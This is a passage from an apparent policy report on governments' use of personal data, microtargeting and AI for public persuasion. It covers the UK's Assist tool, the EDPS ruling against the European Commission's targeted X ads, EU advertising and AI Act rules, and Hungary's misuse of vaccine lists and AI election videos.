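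Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the software can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. The campaign group relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements, so much of this is inference. The findings concern surveillance and are not evidence that the agencies use AI to persuade the British public.

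Privacy International also says that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails". That is a fair description of the rules written specifically for AI, but the agencies still need warrants or other authorisations to keep large collections of personal data, and an independent commissioner inspects their work. In 2024 parliament relaxed the authorisation rules for collections in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which may include public posts. An agency head can now authorise the use of such a collection without a judge's separate approval if a judge has already approved its category.

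The government's main unit for tracking online disinformation was set up inside an ordinary ministry, so general data protection law applies to it, subject to any national security exemption. Ministers created it in 2019 as the Counter Disinformation Unit and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. It looks for disinformation that threatens national security or public safety, and can report posts that may break a platform's rules to that platform. It has paid Logically, a company that used AI to search social media for disinformation.

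The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2023 that this unit and others had recorded posts by politicians, academics and journalists who criticised the government's pandemic policies. The government replied that the unit studied trends, not individuals. Some of the critics had obtained their records by requesting their own data, a right they would not have had under Singapore's data protection act. During riots in August 2024, the unit alerted TikTok to complaints about "two-tier" policing, according to emails that a US congressional committee later released. That is close to monitoring criticism of the government, although the unit was responding to real violence. There is no public evidence that it sends tailored messages to the people whose posts it reads.

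### AI tools for government communicators

The British government is much more open about using AI to write its messages. Its communications staff have a tool called Assist, based on a large language model. The OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026) dates the prototype to November 2023 and the launch to April 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, an official transparency record, says the tool offers more than 50 ready-made prompts for communications work.

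Staff can use Assist to draft press releases and social media posts, plan campaigns and measure their results. According to Government Communications, one prompt applies COM-B, a public health model that explains behaviour by people's capability, opportunity and motivation. Assist is therefore persuasive AI, because it can help an official work out why people behave as they do and then draft a message to change that behaviour.

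The Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) reports 6,500 users, who save an average of three and a half weeks each a year. The OECD gives 6,500 as the size of the whole profession, so the user count may include people who have access to the tool but seldom use it.

According to the Government Communication Service's *Privacy Notice for Government Communications Service (GCS) Assist* (2024), Assist may process a citizen's data when staff write about her or reply to her. The public descriptions do not mention using her data to work out how to persuade her, or any link between Assist and audiences on Meta or Google. But an official who has already chosen eight audiences could easily ask Assist for eight versions of a message without entering any citizen's data.

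The rules for such work are mostly government policy. In January 2026 the minister Thomas-Symonds told parliament that official communications must follow a digital safety framework and Government Communications' *Generative AI policy* (*Information Services*, 2026). The first version of that policy, issued in 2023, barred staff from using generative AI to mislead the public or to alter existing content in a way that changed its meaning. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing would have broken that rule. Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet For senior leaders* (2025) also requires staff to have a person review everything Assist produces.

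Government Communications also requires messages to be objective, non-partisan, relevant to the government's responsibilities and an appropriate use of public funds. These rules give citizens some protection from dishonest messages, but they depend on civil servants and their managers to enforce them. An honest message can also comply with all four while being shown to only a few hundred people.

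### Do the campaigns prevent harm?

The NCA's six-month campaign provides the best evidence for the government's side. During the campaign, purchases of denial-of-service attacks stopped growing in Britain while attacks rose sharply in comparable countries, according to an evaluation that Collier and colleagues cite. The comparison makes a worldwide decline an unlikely explanation, but other events in Britain, such as the NCA's visits to young people's homes, could have contributed. If the warnings worked, they spared some teenagers a criminal record. Collier co-wrote the evaluation and is a leading critic of government targeting, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the campaign's effect.

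There is also a good argument that the state should not leave targeted persuasion to others. Fraudsters and extremists already use online platforms to reach vulnerable people, and Collier and colleagues find it compelling that the state has some duty to respond or to help communities do so. This argument is stronger for placing a warning next to an illegal service than for advertising a government's own policies. Whether such targeting is compatible with democracy is a separate dispute.

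There is little evidence of success for most campaigns. Prevented harm is harder to measure than sales. The Home Office, for example, cannot easily count the fires prevented by advertising to candle buyers. Police Scotland ran a campaign against child sexual abuse from 2019 to 2021, and its reach and engagement generally grew. Those figures show that more people saw and responded to the advertisements, but they do not show whether fewer people committed offences.

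Campaigns can also backfire. Collier and colleagues give the example of anti-violence advertisements whose pictures of knives made viewers more likely to carry one. They also suspect that campaigns that frighten migrants make them less willing to seek help from the authorities. Another campaign, against knife crime, used London chicken restaurants to reach young Black people and provoked accusations of discrimination. It also included targeted online advertisements, but the public anger was mostly about what people could see in the restaurants.

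## European Commission: political targeting on X ruled unlawful

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had unlawfully used people's political views to target advertisements for one of its own bills. No exemption covered the campaign. The GDPR does not apply to EU institutions, but Regulation 2018/1725 imposes nearly the same duties on them, and the Supervisor, an independent authority, enforces it.

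The case concerns profiling and microtargeting more than persuasive AI. X's software selected the audience automatically, but there is no evidence that AI wrote the advertisements.

### The campaign in the Netherlands

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material. The law, which opponents call "chat control", would let national authorities order online services to scan users' messages, including encrypted ones. It needed the support of the European Parliament and most member states. The Netherlands was among its firmest opponents, according to heise online's *Advertising for chat control*.

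In September 2023 the Commission's home affairs department hired a contractor to promote the bill on X to adults in the Netherlands. One post claimed that 95% of Dutch people considered detecting such material more important than online privacy.

X lets advertisers choose an audience by the words people search for or use in their posts. The Commission used this tool to leave people out. Jones, in *EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill*, lists the excluded keywords:

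- "brexit" and "#Qatargate", a corruption scandal in the European Parliament;
- Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni, leading right-wing politicians in France and Italy;
- Alternative für Deutschland and Vox, right-wing parties in Germany and Spain;
- "Christian" and "Christian-phobia".

The privacy campaign group noyb concluded that the Commission wanted to reach only liberal and left-wing users. Advertisers also exclude divisive words to keep their ads out of angry arguments, which could explain part of the list. But the Commission's own explanation, according to heise online, was that focusing on a specific group would make the most of a small budget.

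Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, found the keywords in the ad library that EU law requires X to publish. Without that library, the people X left out would have had no way of knowing they had been excluded. The IAPP reported that the Commission later fined X €120 million, partly because the library was not transparent enough.

On 16 November 2023 noyb complained to the supervisor on behalf of a person whose data the campaign had used. A month later it complained to the Dutch regulator about X, whose own rules forbade targeting by religion or political affiliation. According to Jones, X had tightened those rules under pressure from the Commission.

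### Why the targeting was unlawful

The supervisor decided the case on 13 December 2024, according to the timeline in noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*. It had to consider whether the keywords involved sensitive data, whether the Commission was responsible for what X did with them, and whether any legal basis allowed the targeting.

Someone who searches for Giorgia Meloni might be a supporter, an opponent or a student writing an essay, so the search does not declare a political opinion. noyb argued that the keywords were nonetheless "proxy data", meaning data so closely associated with political views that advertisers use it as a substitute for them. The supervisor agreed that the campaign had used sensitive data.

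The EU's Court of Justice had already made this conclusion likely. In 2022 it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal something only by inference. In July 2023 it added that the ban on using sensitive data applies whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the controller was looking for sensitive information. On that reasoning, it did not matter that X would have misjudged the student. It also did not matter that the Commission was excluding people, because X had to check users' searches and posts before it could leave anyone out.

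This strengthens the case for treating the labour ministry's label, "might come round", as sensitive data. Bennett had found little legal analysis of whether a view on a single policy is a "political opinion". Brexit is a single policy, though it was only one of several keywords.

The Commission never received a list of the users whom X included or excluded. The supervisor nevertheless held that the Commission was a controller and fully liable for the unlawful targeting, according to noyb. This fits the court's 2018 ruling that the operator of a Facebook page was a joint controller. The Commission had defined the excluded keywords, and it remained responsible for them even though a contractor entered them.

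The supervisor's decision is an example of a data protection authority applying the 2018 ruling to a public body's advertising, though the decision does not bind the British regulator.

As a controller, the Commission needed a legal basis for using personal data and an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Explicit consent would have provided both, but according to the decision, as quoted by heise online, it was "undisputed" that the Commission had not obtained the complainant's explicit consent. The Commission relied instead on the public interest, arguing that the Treaty on European Union authorises it to give the public political information.

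The supervisor accepted that the treaty gives the Commission broad authority to inform the public, but held that this authority could not support microtargeted political advertising. The law on sensitive data helps explain why. An institution may use such data for reasons of substantial public interest only under a law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. A general treaty provision about informing citizens contains no safeguards for people whose political views an advertiser infers.

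Similarly, an act requiring the labour ministry to inform the public about pensions might support a campaign addressed to everybody but, on the supervisor's reasoning, not advertisements targeted at people based on their presumed opinions. National regulators do not have to follow the decision, but courts are meant to interpret the regulation for EU institutions and the GDPR alike because the two are so similar.

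### The Commission's defence

The Commission's argument about money deserves some weight, since an institution that proposes a law should be able to explain it without wasting its budget. This justifies advertising in Dutch to adults in a country where the bill was in trouble, but not sorting those adults by their politics. The people most likely to distrust an EU bill also have the most reason to want the Commission to answer their objections, but the keywords made them less likely to hear its case.

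When noyb complained, a Commission spokesman said the Commission was reviewing the campaign, that it regularly updated its guidance for social media managers, and that external contractors had to apply the rules in full. Jones notes that Meta had already removed advertisements by the same department in three languages in June 2022 because they did not state who had paid for them.

The supervisor had expressed "serious concerns" about the bill in a joint opinion in July 2022, so someone sympathetic to the Commission might also question the supervisor's neutrality. But the finding did not depend on the bill's merits. The Commission had no consent, and the treaty provision it relied on would have been just as general whatever bill the advertisements promoted.

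noyb had also objected that the advertisements were misleading because they did not mention the bill's negative effects. Data protection law offered little help with that complaint. If the Commission had shown the same claim about 95% of Dutch people to every adult in the country, without using their data, the case against the targeting would have disappeared and the claim would have been no more accurate.

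### Why there was no fine

noyb had asked for a fine and a ban on similar campaigns. The supervisor issued a reprimand, a formal finding that the Commission had broken the law. It considered other measures unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice, according to noyb, which records the case as "partly won".

A fine was always unlikely because, under Regulation 2018/1725, the supervisor can fine an EU institution only for disobeying one of its orders. Fines are capped at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. The money goes into the EU budget, which also funds the Commission.

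The complaint took almost thirteen months to resolve, and the advertisements had long since ended. The result was modest, but the complainant did obtain a published ruling from an authority outside the Commission. A Singaporean or Malaysian could not get such a ruling under their country's data protection act. Within a member state, the result depends on the national regulator, and Hungary's has been much less willing to act against its government.

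### National security and policing

A government could try to avoid the same outcome by connecting its campaign to national security. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If a domestic intelligence service read posts about the pension reform to look for foreign interference, it would be restricted by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but not by the GDPR.

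The labour ministry could not use this exclusion for its own campaign. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the exclusion covers work intended to safeguard national security, and that an activity does not qualify merely because a public authority carries it out. If the intelligence service gave the ministry a list of the reform's critics, the ministry would still need a legal basis under the GDPR to advertise to them. Under India's act, a ministry's use of data from an exempt agency would also be exempt.

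The GDPR lets member states restrict people's rights on grounds that include social security, so a government might try to exempt its labour ministry from having to tell people that it had classified them or give them copies of their data. But paying pensions does not obviously require secrecy about persuasion. Even a valid restriction would not solve the ministry's main problem, because states cannot use this power to remove the need for a legal basis or the ban on using sensitive data.

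Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR when the police and similar authorities use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime. Each member state implements it through its own law. The police may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and may delay or refuse to tell people about an investigation. The directive would cover police who read posts about the reform because they expected a riot. It would probably also cover a police force that ran a campaign like the British one against denial-of-service attacks, since that was meant to prevent crime.

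The labour ministry has no policing role, so the directive would not cover its advertising. If the police offered the ministry their analysis of the posts, a law would have to authorise the new use, and the GDPR would apply to that use.

### When a government message is a political advertisement

The EU now has rules on political advertising that would have made the Commission's campaign harder to defend. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. It covers messages that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process. It also covers most messages from political actors, who include government ministers and members of most EU institutions.

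Official information from a public authority or a minister does not count as political advertising unless it is liable and designed to influence one of those processes. The regulation's recitals give an example of exempt information: a press release that announces a bill and explains the policy behind it.

The labour ministry's messages could fall on either side of this line:

- A press release that explains why the government wants to raise the retirement age is official information.
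- A paid advertisement that urges people to support the reform while parliament is debating it is very probably political advertising.
- Once parliament has passed the reform, a notice telling 64-year-olds when they can retire is official information again.

Cases between these examples are open to argument. Whoever classifies a message has to consider its content, timing, objective and target audience, among other things. A ministry that showed a supposedly neutral explanation only to people who might change their minds would therefore weaken its claim that it was just informing the public.

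A paid political advertisement must carry a label showing the sponsor, any bill the advertisement concerns, and whether the sponsor or platform targeted it. According to *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU*, an article on the new rules, a controller may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned, that person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, and there is no profiling based on sensitive data. The maximum fine is 6% of the sponsor's or advertising company's annual income or budget, or of its worldwide turnover, as applicable.

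This settles much of what the GDPR leaves arguable for the ministry. If the ministry asks a platform to show an advertisement for the bill to people aged 50 to 60, the platform uses personal data about their age, so those people must have explicitly agreed to political targeting. The ministry cannot select people labelled "might come round" even with their consent, because the label comes from profiling their political opinions. The Commission's advertisements on X would probably have failed all three conditions.

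The regulation also supports the supervisor's view of responsibility. Its recitals state that a sponsor and an advertising company will regularly be joint controllers, and can be even when only one of them has access to the data.

*Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* identifies a gap in the labelling duties, which do not cover unpaid posts. A ministry can publish a video on its own account, and the platform's software can recommend it to the people most likely to watch, without anyone selling an advertisement. But the regulation's rules on using personal data also cover "in-house" work, so they could apply if the ministry used its own list to email a tailored appeal for the bill.

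Paid messages can also fall outside the regulation. When no election is approaching, a campaign might praise a reform that parliament passed long ago, and the ministry could argue that this is public information that influences no current process. The regulation also does not restrict the content of political advertisements, so a correctly labelled advertisement can still mislead. In practice, the ministry might struggle to place political advertisements on the largest platforms, since Meta and Google have stopped accepting them in the EU.

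### What the AI Act adds

Data protection law hardly applies to messages an AI model writes for a general audience. The EU's AI Act covers some of these messages because its duties do not depend on personal data.

The act excludes AI systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, as it does in Brazil's data protection law. If an intelligence service lent its text analysis software to the labour ministry for the pension campaign, the act would apply to that use.

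Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A complainant would have to show that the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

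Suppose the labour ministry's model writes that the pension system will run out of money unless people work longer, and picks the wording that most worries manual workers in their fifties. This is probably lawful, even if the wording is one-sided, because frightening people into supporting a bill does not clearly cause them significant harm. Now suppose the model falsely tells the same workers that they will lose their pensions unless they claim early, when claiming early permanently reduces their payments. The ban might apply here, because the deception leads workers to make a decision that loses them money. The act therefore deals better with AI that cheats individuals than with AI that misleads them about politics.

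The act also sets duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A tool for winning support for a pension bill would not obviously count as high-risk, since parliament, not the public, will vote on the bill. It might count if the ministry used it to win votes for the governing party.

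The disclosure duties are easier to apply. People who talk to a ministry's chatbot must normally be able to tell that it is an AI system. A ministry that publishes a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic, must disclose that the content is artificial or altered. If an EU ministry had used AI to alter a photograph of an arrested woman so that it showed her sobbing, as the White House's picture did, it would have had to disclose the alteration.

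AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. An official who checked eight versions of the pension message before release could publish all eight without mentioning AI. The exception is reasonable for a press release that a civil servant has properly edited, but here readers would not learn that the ministry had produced a separate version for each group.

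### The omnibus changes

The disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2026, despite a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed two sets of amendments, which it called digital omnibuses, one to the AI Act and one mainly to data law.

The first is now law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act after delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. It postponed the duties for the category that includes election tools by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A government that uses such a tool in an election before then will not have to meet those duties.

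The amendments kept the ban on manipulation and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act overregulates and that the amendments mostly give the EU more time. Neither the delay nor the new bans would change much for the labour ministry's campaign.

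The data omnibus could matter more, because the Commission proposed that information should count as personal data only for a body that can reasonably identify the person. A ministry that received posts with codes in place of account names might then argue that it held no personal data, even if the platform could match the codes to people. A leaked earlier draft would also have limited the special protection for sensitive data to data that reveal sensitive information directly. That change would have undermined the reasoning in the Commission's own case, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

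On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) still sees a weakening of data protection, partly because the Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

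Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and until they do, the labour ministry remains subject to the existing GDPR.

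## Hungary: public-service data and AI videos in election campaigns

In December 2020, the Hungarian government began collecting email addresses from people who wanted a coronavirus vaccine, and it used them for political messages for years. The GDPR applied throughout, and Hungary's regulator, the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH), could impose fines and order deletion. No court gave a final ruling against the government until August 2026, a much longer wait than the almost thirteen months it took to get a ruling on the complaint against the European Commission.

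Viktor Orbán led that government, and his party, Fidesz, ruled from 2010 until it lost the election of 12 April 2026. Its campaign for that election also relied heavily on AI-made videos. A stricter regulator could have stopped the emails but done little about a video that used nobody's personal data.

### Human Rights Watch's study of the 2022 election

The main evidence on the emails comes from Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022). The group's researchers interviewed 35 people, including privacy experts, political consultants and party representatives. Nine people described how campaigns had misused their data. The researchers also reviewed screenshots of messages and decisions by courts and the regulator, and ran a privacy scanner on party websites.

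They had no access to any party's voter database, so they could not check what it contained. They did not present the nine accounts as representative or claim that the misuse of data decided the election.

Human Rights Watch found that the government had reused the contact details of people who registered for a vaccine, applied for tax benefits or joined a mandatory professional association. These people received messages supporting Fidesz's campaign. Opposition parties did not have the state's lists and collected data through petitions and signature drives instead. Human Rights Watch criticised them for being opaque about it.

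### One email, from form to inbox

The vaccine website, Vakcinainfó, asked people for personal details and consent to contact them. According to Népszava's *Megvan a jogerős ítélet, nem lehetett volna az Orbán-kormány propagandáját küldeni* (2026), the consent covered "further contact", requests for opinions, information and "sending electronic mail". A 36-year-old woman from the Budapest area told Human Rights Watch that she felt unable to refuse because she needed the vaccine. "This was not a free choice and that's why I was so angry," she said.

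The government kept the addresses after the epidemic ended and used them to promote its national consultations, which are questionnaires on political subjects, and its "anti-war" election campaigns. In March 2026, people who had given their address when they asked for a vaccine five years earlier received an email that warned of a threat from Ukraine. It also invited them to a speech by Orbán, the leader of the governing party, on the 15 March national holiday, four weeks before the election.

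The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) sued on behalf of one recipient. It won in a lower court, but people on the list then received another political message. In August 2026 the Budapest Court of Appeal ruled that the recipients had consented only to uses connected with vaccination and managing the epidemic, so every other message was unlawful.

The court based its reasoning on purpose limitation. "Sending electronic mail" describes what an office does with an address but not what the mail will be about. On this reasoning, a labour ministry that had pensioners' consent to send them "information" could not use that consent to promote a higher retirement age.

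Hungary's election commission could not rule on whether a breach of data protection law also made an election unfair, and Human Rights Watch recommended giving it that power. In India, by contrast, officials stopped the prime minister's WhatsApp letters within days of the election code taking effect.

### The regulator under Orbán

NAIH replaced an earlier data protection commissioner in 2012. The commissioner had objected to a national consultation in 2011 because its questionnaires carried barcodes that could link them to their recipients. NAIH announced that it disagreed with the commissioner's decision. The paper questionnaires were destroyed in July 2012, but the former commissioner said that the electronic database of respondents should also have been deleted and had not been. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending the commissioner's term early.

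One of NAIH's inquiries concerned the "Kubatov list", Fidesz's database of voters, named after the party's director, Gábor Kubatov. According to Hungarian news outlets, activists go door to door and give each voter a code, such as T for a supporter, E for an opponent and B for someone undecided. The code B resembles the imaginary labour ministry's label "might come round". Fidesz says the list is a lawful register of sympathisers.

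The GDPR lets parties keep data about the political opinions of their members and regular contacts without explicit consent. A voter who told a Fidesz activist to go away is neither a member nor a regular contact, so NAIH mainly had to decide whether Fidesz could record the views of people who had never consented.

The regulator finished its inquiry in December 2020 without settling that question. It found that Fidesz had not informed people properly, and recommended a larger font for the privacy notice, a way to verify deletions and better internal procedures. Ádám Remport, a lawyer at TASZ, said NAIH had "circumvented the main issue".

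Courts were more willing to rule against Fidesz. In 2020 a TASZ client won a case over campaign emails he received before the 2019 local elections, because the party could not prove that it had obtained his address legally. But a lawsuit by one person is a slow way to deal with a mailing list, and NAIH could have ordered changes for everyone on it.

### The government side's reply

Századvég, a research institute aligned with Orbán's government, published a long rebuttal of Human Rights Watch's study. It argued that personal data had become better protected since 2010 because NAIH has no superior body, nobody may instruct it, anyone can ask it to investigate, and it can impose fines, which the old commissioner could not do. Századvég also accused Human Rights Watch of political bias and of drawing vague conclusions without objective criteria.

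The points about NAIH's legal independence mostly describe what the law says, and the GDPR requires that independence anyway. They do not show that NAIH used its powers against the government or explain why people who had registered for a vaccine received political emails.

Századvég's complaint about method is stronger, since nine accounts cannot show how common a practice is. But proving that the mailing took place did not require a sample, because recipients could show the emails. The Court of Appeal has since confirmed that this use of the vaccine list was unlawful. Its judgment does not cover the tax or professional association data, for which the evidence still comes mainly from Human Rights Watch.

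### Government, party and proxies in 2026

Three sets of people campaigned for Orbán in 2026, and data protection law reached them to different degrees.

The government had the state's contact lists and public money. Besides the vaccine emails, it sent farmers a letter about Brussels and Ukraine through the state's online administration portal. It also held non-binding national consultations. Experts told Human Rights Watch that Fidesz used these to update its voter database, a claim the group could not verify. *Túlfeszített húr* (2026), an account of Fidesz propaganda by the media monitor Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, describes government communication and campaigning as mixed together. The GDPR covered all of the government's mailing lists and would have covered any transfer of consultation replies to the party.

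Fidesz was a controller under the GDPR for its voter database and for any list its activists took from door to door. It also published AI-made videos on its own Facebook pages. Posting a video does not require a list of voters, so the GDPR placed few limits on these posts.

The proxies were friendly media companies and campaign organisations formally separate from both. Those that used personal data to choose an audience had duties under the GDPR, probably shared with the platform. To enforce these duties, a regulator would first have had to find out who was behind a newly created Facebook page.

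According to Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, government agencies, Fidesz politicians, pro-government media and proxy organisations together spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Meta and Google in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. The figure is good evidence of how lopsided the advertising was, but it doesn't separate spending by these groups or show how much of the money came from taxpayers.

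Századvég defended Hungary's spending rules in 2022 by citing a limit of 5 million forints on spending during the campaign period. Such a limit does not cover advertising bought more than six months before the vote.

### The AI videos

Political Capital found that Fidesz-aligned campaigners used AI-generated content far more than their opponents did. Much of it attacked the opposition Tisza party and its leader, Péter Magyar, or showed invented scenes of what would happen if Tisza won.

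The video that caused the most outrage showed a young girl waiting for her father to come home from war, and then his captors executing him. It looked fully realistic, and its message was that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Fidesz's central Facebook page and its Budapest branch published the video, which got 842,000 and 714,000 views respectively in a country of fewer than ten million people. These counts presumably include repeat views.

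If the girl and her father are invented, the video contains no personal data. But a video that shows Magyar saying things he never said uses the face and voice of an identified man, so he could at least argue that the GDPR applies. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes would fit both videos better, but it took effect nearly four months after the election.

Other material was forged, but there is no clear proof that AI was involved. Daily News Hungary reports that a court ordered the news site Index to correct its story about a supposed Tisza tax plan, and that the documents lacked official markings and misnamed parts of the party. In the outlet's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*, Magyar speaks of "AI-assisted forgeries", but he was a rival candidate in the middle of a campaign.

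Nor is there public evidence that the government used AI to write its emails or to tailor them to individual recipients.

### After Meta and Google stopped political advertising

Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in the autumn of 2025, shortly before the EU's new rules on such advertising took effect. Most paid political advertising in Hungary then disappeared, and Fidesz lost a large advantage.

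Some political advertising continued in disguise after the platforms banned it. Political Capital describes proxy organisations that set up new Facebook pages only to run advertisements and relaunched advertisements almost as soon as Meta removed them. Some pages copied the look of another opposition party to attack Tisza's candidates. Fictional or stylised scenes without recognisable politicians seemed to get past the filters more easily, and AI makes such scenes cheap to produce. The ban may therefore have given campaigners another reason to use AI.

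These tricks did not make up for the loss of ordinary advertising. Campaigners could still post for free, and Fidesz posted two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms. But free posts spread mainly when people respond to them. In the last week of the campaign, Magyar posted 61 times on Facebook and Orbán 81 times, but Magyar received about 50% more interactions.

### Why the messages failed

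Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to change the constitution. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk won the remaining six.

Political Capital gives several explanations and places much emphasis on voters' own experience. People were dissatisfied with living standards, health care and corruption, and Orbán could no longer persuade them that foreign enemies were to blame. Until 2024, many dissatisfied voters had also seen no realistic alternative to him. By June 2025, 53% of people considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz.

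Orbán was already behind in the June polls, when Fidesz-aligned advertisers were outspending everyone else by a wide margin. The end of political advertising therefore probably did not decide the election, though the ban may have made it harder for him to recover.

The think tank also argues that the campaign relied too heavily on fear. In 2025, 46% of Hungarians saw war as an imminent danger. By 2026 only 29% did, although the campaign was warning them that it was. Among government supporters, 78% accepted that Ukraine and Western actors wanted to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider population rejected this. The message seems to have kept Fidesz's own voters but won few others.

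A similar message had helped Orbán in 2022, when he presented himself as the candidate of peace. In 2026, reports of his government's close contacts with Moscow made the same policy look like dependence on Russia. Magyar also had leaks from inside the Fidesz campaign, which let him warn voters about smears before they appeared. Political Capital thinks these warnings weakened the smears, but it is not neutral on this point, since it names itself among the organisations whose warnings about Russian influence helped.

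Its last explanation is that Fidesz believed its own propaganda. Friendly pollsters told the party's leaders that they were winning, so they saw little reason to change course.

The evidence about the AI videos in particular is weaker. In a survey a few weeks before the vote, 73% of social media users said they had come across manipulative AI-made political content, and 90% of respondents called its use in politics entirely unacceptable. Political Capital concludes that the videos probably did not work, but people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. The same research found that AI content had misled more than a third of those who came across it and left another 52% unsure whether it was real.

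A single election cannot show how persuasive the videos were, because no one knows how Hungarians would have voted without them. Fidesz might have won 34% of the vote without the girl's story, or 38%. The high number of interactions on Magyar's posts may have been a result of his popularity rather than a cause. The effect of the vaccine emails is also unclear, since Fidesz used them both in 2022, when it won, and in 2026, when it lost.

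The election shows that control of most political advertising, contact details for many citizens and plenty of AI-generated video are not enough to keep an unpopular government in power against a credible opponent. That is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about close races, where moving one voter in a hundred could change the result.

### Since the election

TASZ says the new government must delete the vaccine list immediately, as RTL's *Bíróság* (2026) also reports. On 18 September, NAIH said it would follow the court's interpretation of consent and told all controllers to review how they use contact details, according to Ancsy's *NAIH* (2026). This general guidance did not order the list to be deleted.

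A second database, from the state programme Gondosóra ("care watch"), has caused a bigger scandal. The programme gives older people a device for calling help. In August the new government disclosed an agreement between Fidesz and the Government Service Centre, the state body that ran the programme (Lesták's *Megvan a bizonyíték* (2026) was an early report). Under the agreement, party activists used personal data to visit Gondosóra users over 78. The users had also received a political message from János Fónagy, a Fidesz politician, saying that "Brussels and its supporters" wanted to enter the war.

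Fidesz does not deny having had the data. Bertalan Havasi, Orbán's longtime press chief, said that any party could have obtained them but the others had not tried, according to Barta's *Havasi Bertalan elismerte, hogy a Fidesz hozzáfért a Gondosóra-program felhasználóinak adataihoz* (2026). Equal access might answer a complaint about unfair competition between parties, but it does not help an 80-year-old woman who wanted an alarm button and had not asked any party to visit her.

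The agreement made Fidesz a data processor, which under the GDPR may use data only on the controller's instructions. If the activists checked whether the devices worked and reported back, Fidesz could say that it had kept to this role. If they noted who might vote for the party, Fidesz was using the data for its own purposes and needed its own legal basis. Ancsy's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, has asked NAIH to establish who had access to the data, whether anyone copied it and whether anyone linked it to other databases. The last question is an obvious one because Gábor Kubatov signed the agreement for Fidesz, according to Tanács in RTL's *Vizsgálják, hogyan kerültek a gondosórások adatai a Fideszhez* (2026).

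NAIH also has to examine its own part in this. Its president, Attila Péterfalvi, says it approved a draft of the processing contract in 2025, but that the draft was a blank form that did not name the processor. Népszava's *Hatósági ellenőrzést indított az adatvédelmi hatóság a Gondosóra program miatt* (2026) reports that NAIH is checking whether Fidesz signed the same text and what the activists did. NAIH could impose a fine. Budapest police have opened a separate investigation into suspected mismanagement of public assets. In late October NAIH was still investigating, and Fidesz maintained that the arrangement was lawful.

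Other inquiries concern data that officials may have used against opponents. A former state secretary approved the dismissal of people who had downloaded Tisza's app, and police suspect the official of misusing personal data, Mészáros reports in *A rendőrség megerősítette, hogy egy volt államtitkárt gyanúsítanak* (2026). A government inspection office also asked a military hospital for protected patients' health data. According to Népszava's *Nemcsak Ruszin-Szendi Romulusz egészségügyi adatai, összesen 61 védett személyé is a KEHI-hez* (2026), the office may have received data on 61 people, including a Tisza politician whose health the pro-Fidesz press wrote about before the election, and nobody has established who approved the release.

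NAIH has become firmer with Fidesz. In October 2026 it found that the party had breached almost every principle of the GDPR by listing the staff of the new asset recovery office, Diószegi-Horváth reports in *A Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság szerint a GDPR szinte valamennyi alapelvét* (2026). Péterfalvi has led NAIH since 2012, so a change of president does not explain the difference. The staff list may have been an easier case than the Kubatov list, and it is also easier to rule against a party that has lost power.

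A decision against Tisza, the new governing party, would be better evidence of NAIH's independence. NAIH's current investigation into how the personal data of users of Tisza's app leaked could lead to one. It had heard nine witnesses by early September, according to Zoltai's *Kilenc tanút már meghallgatott a NAIH a Tisza Világ ügyében* (2026).

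## What experiments show about AI persuasion and personal data

Experiments can measure the effect of the messages themselves, which could not be measured in the Hungarian election. Researchers randomly choose who receives a message, then compare those people with those who did not.

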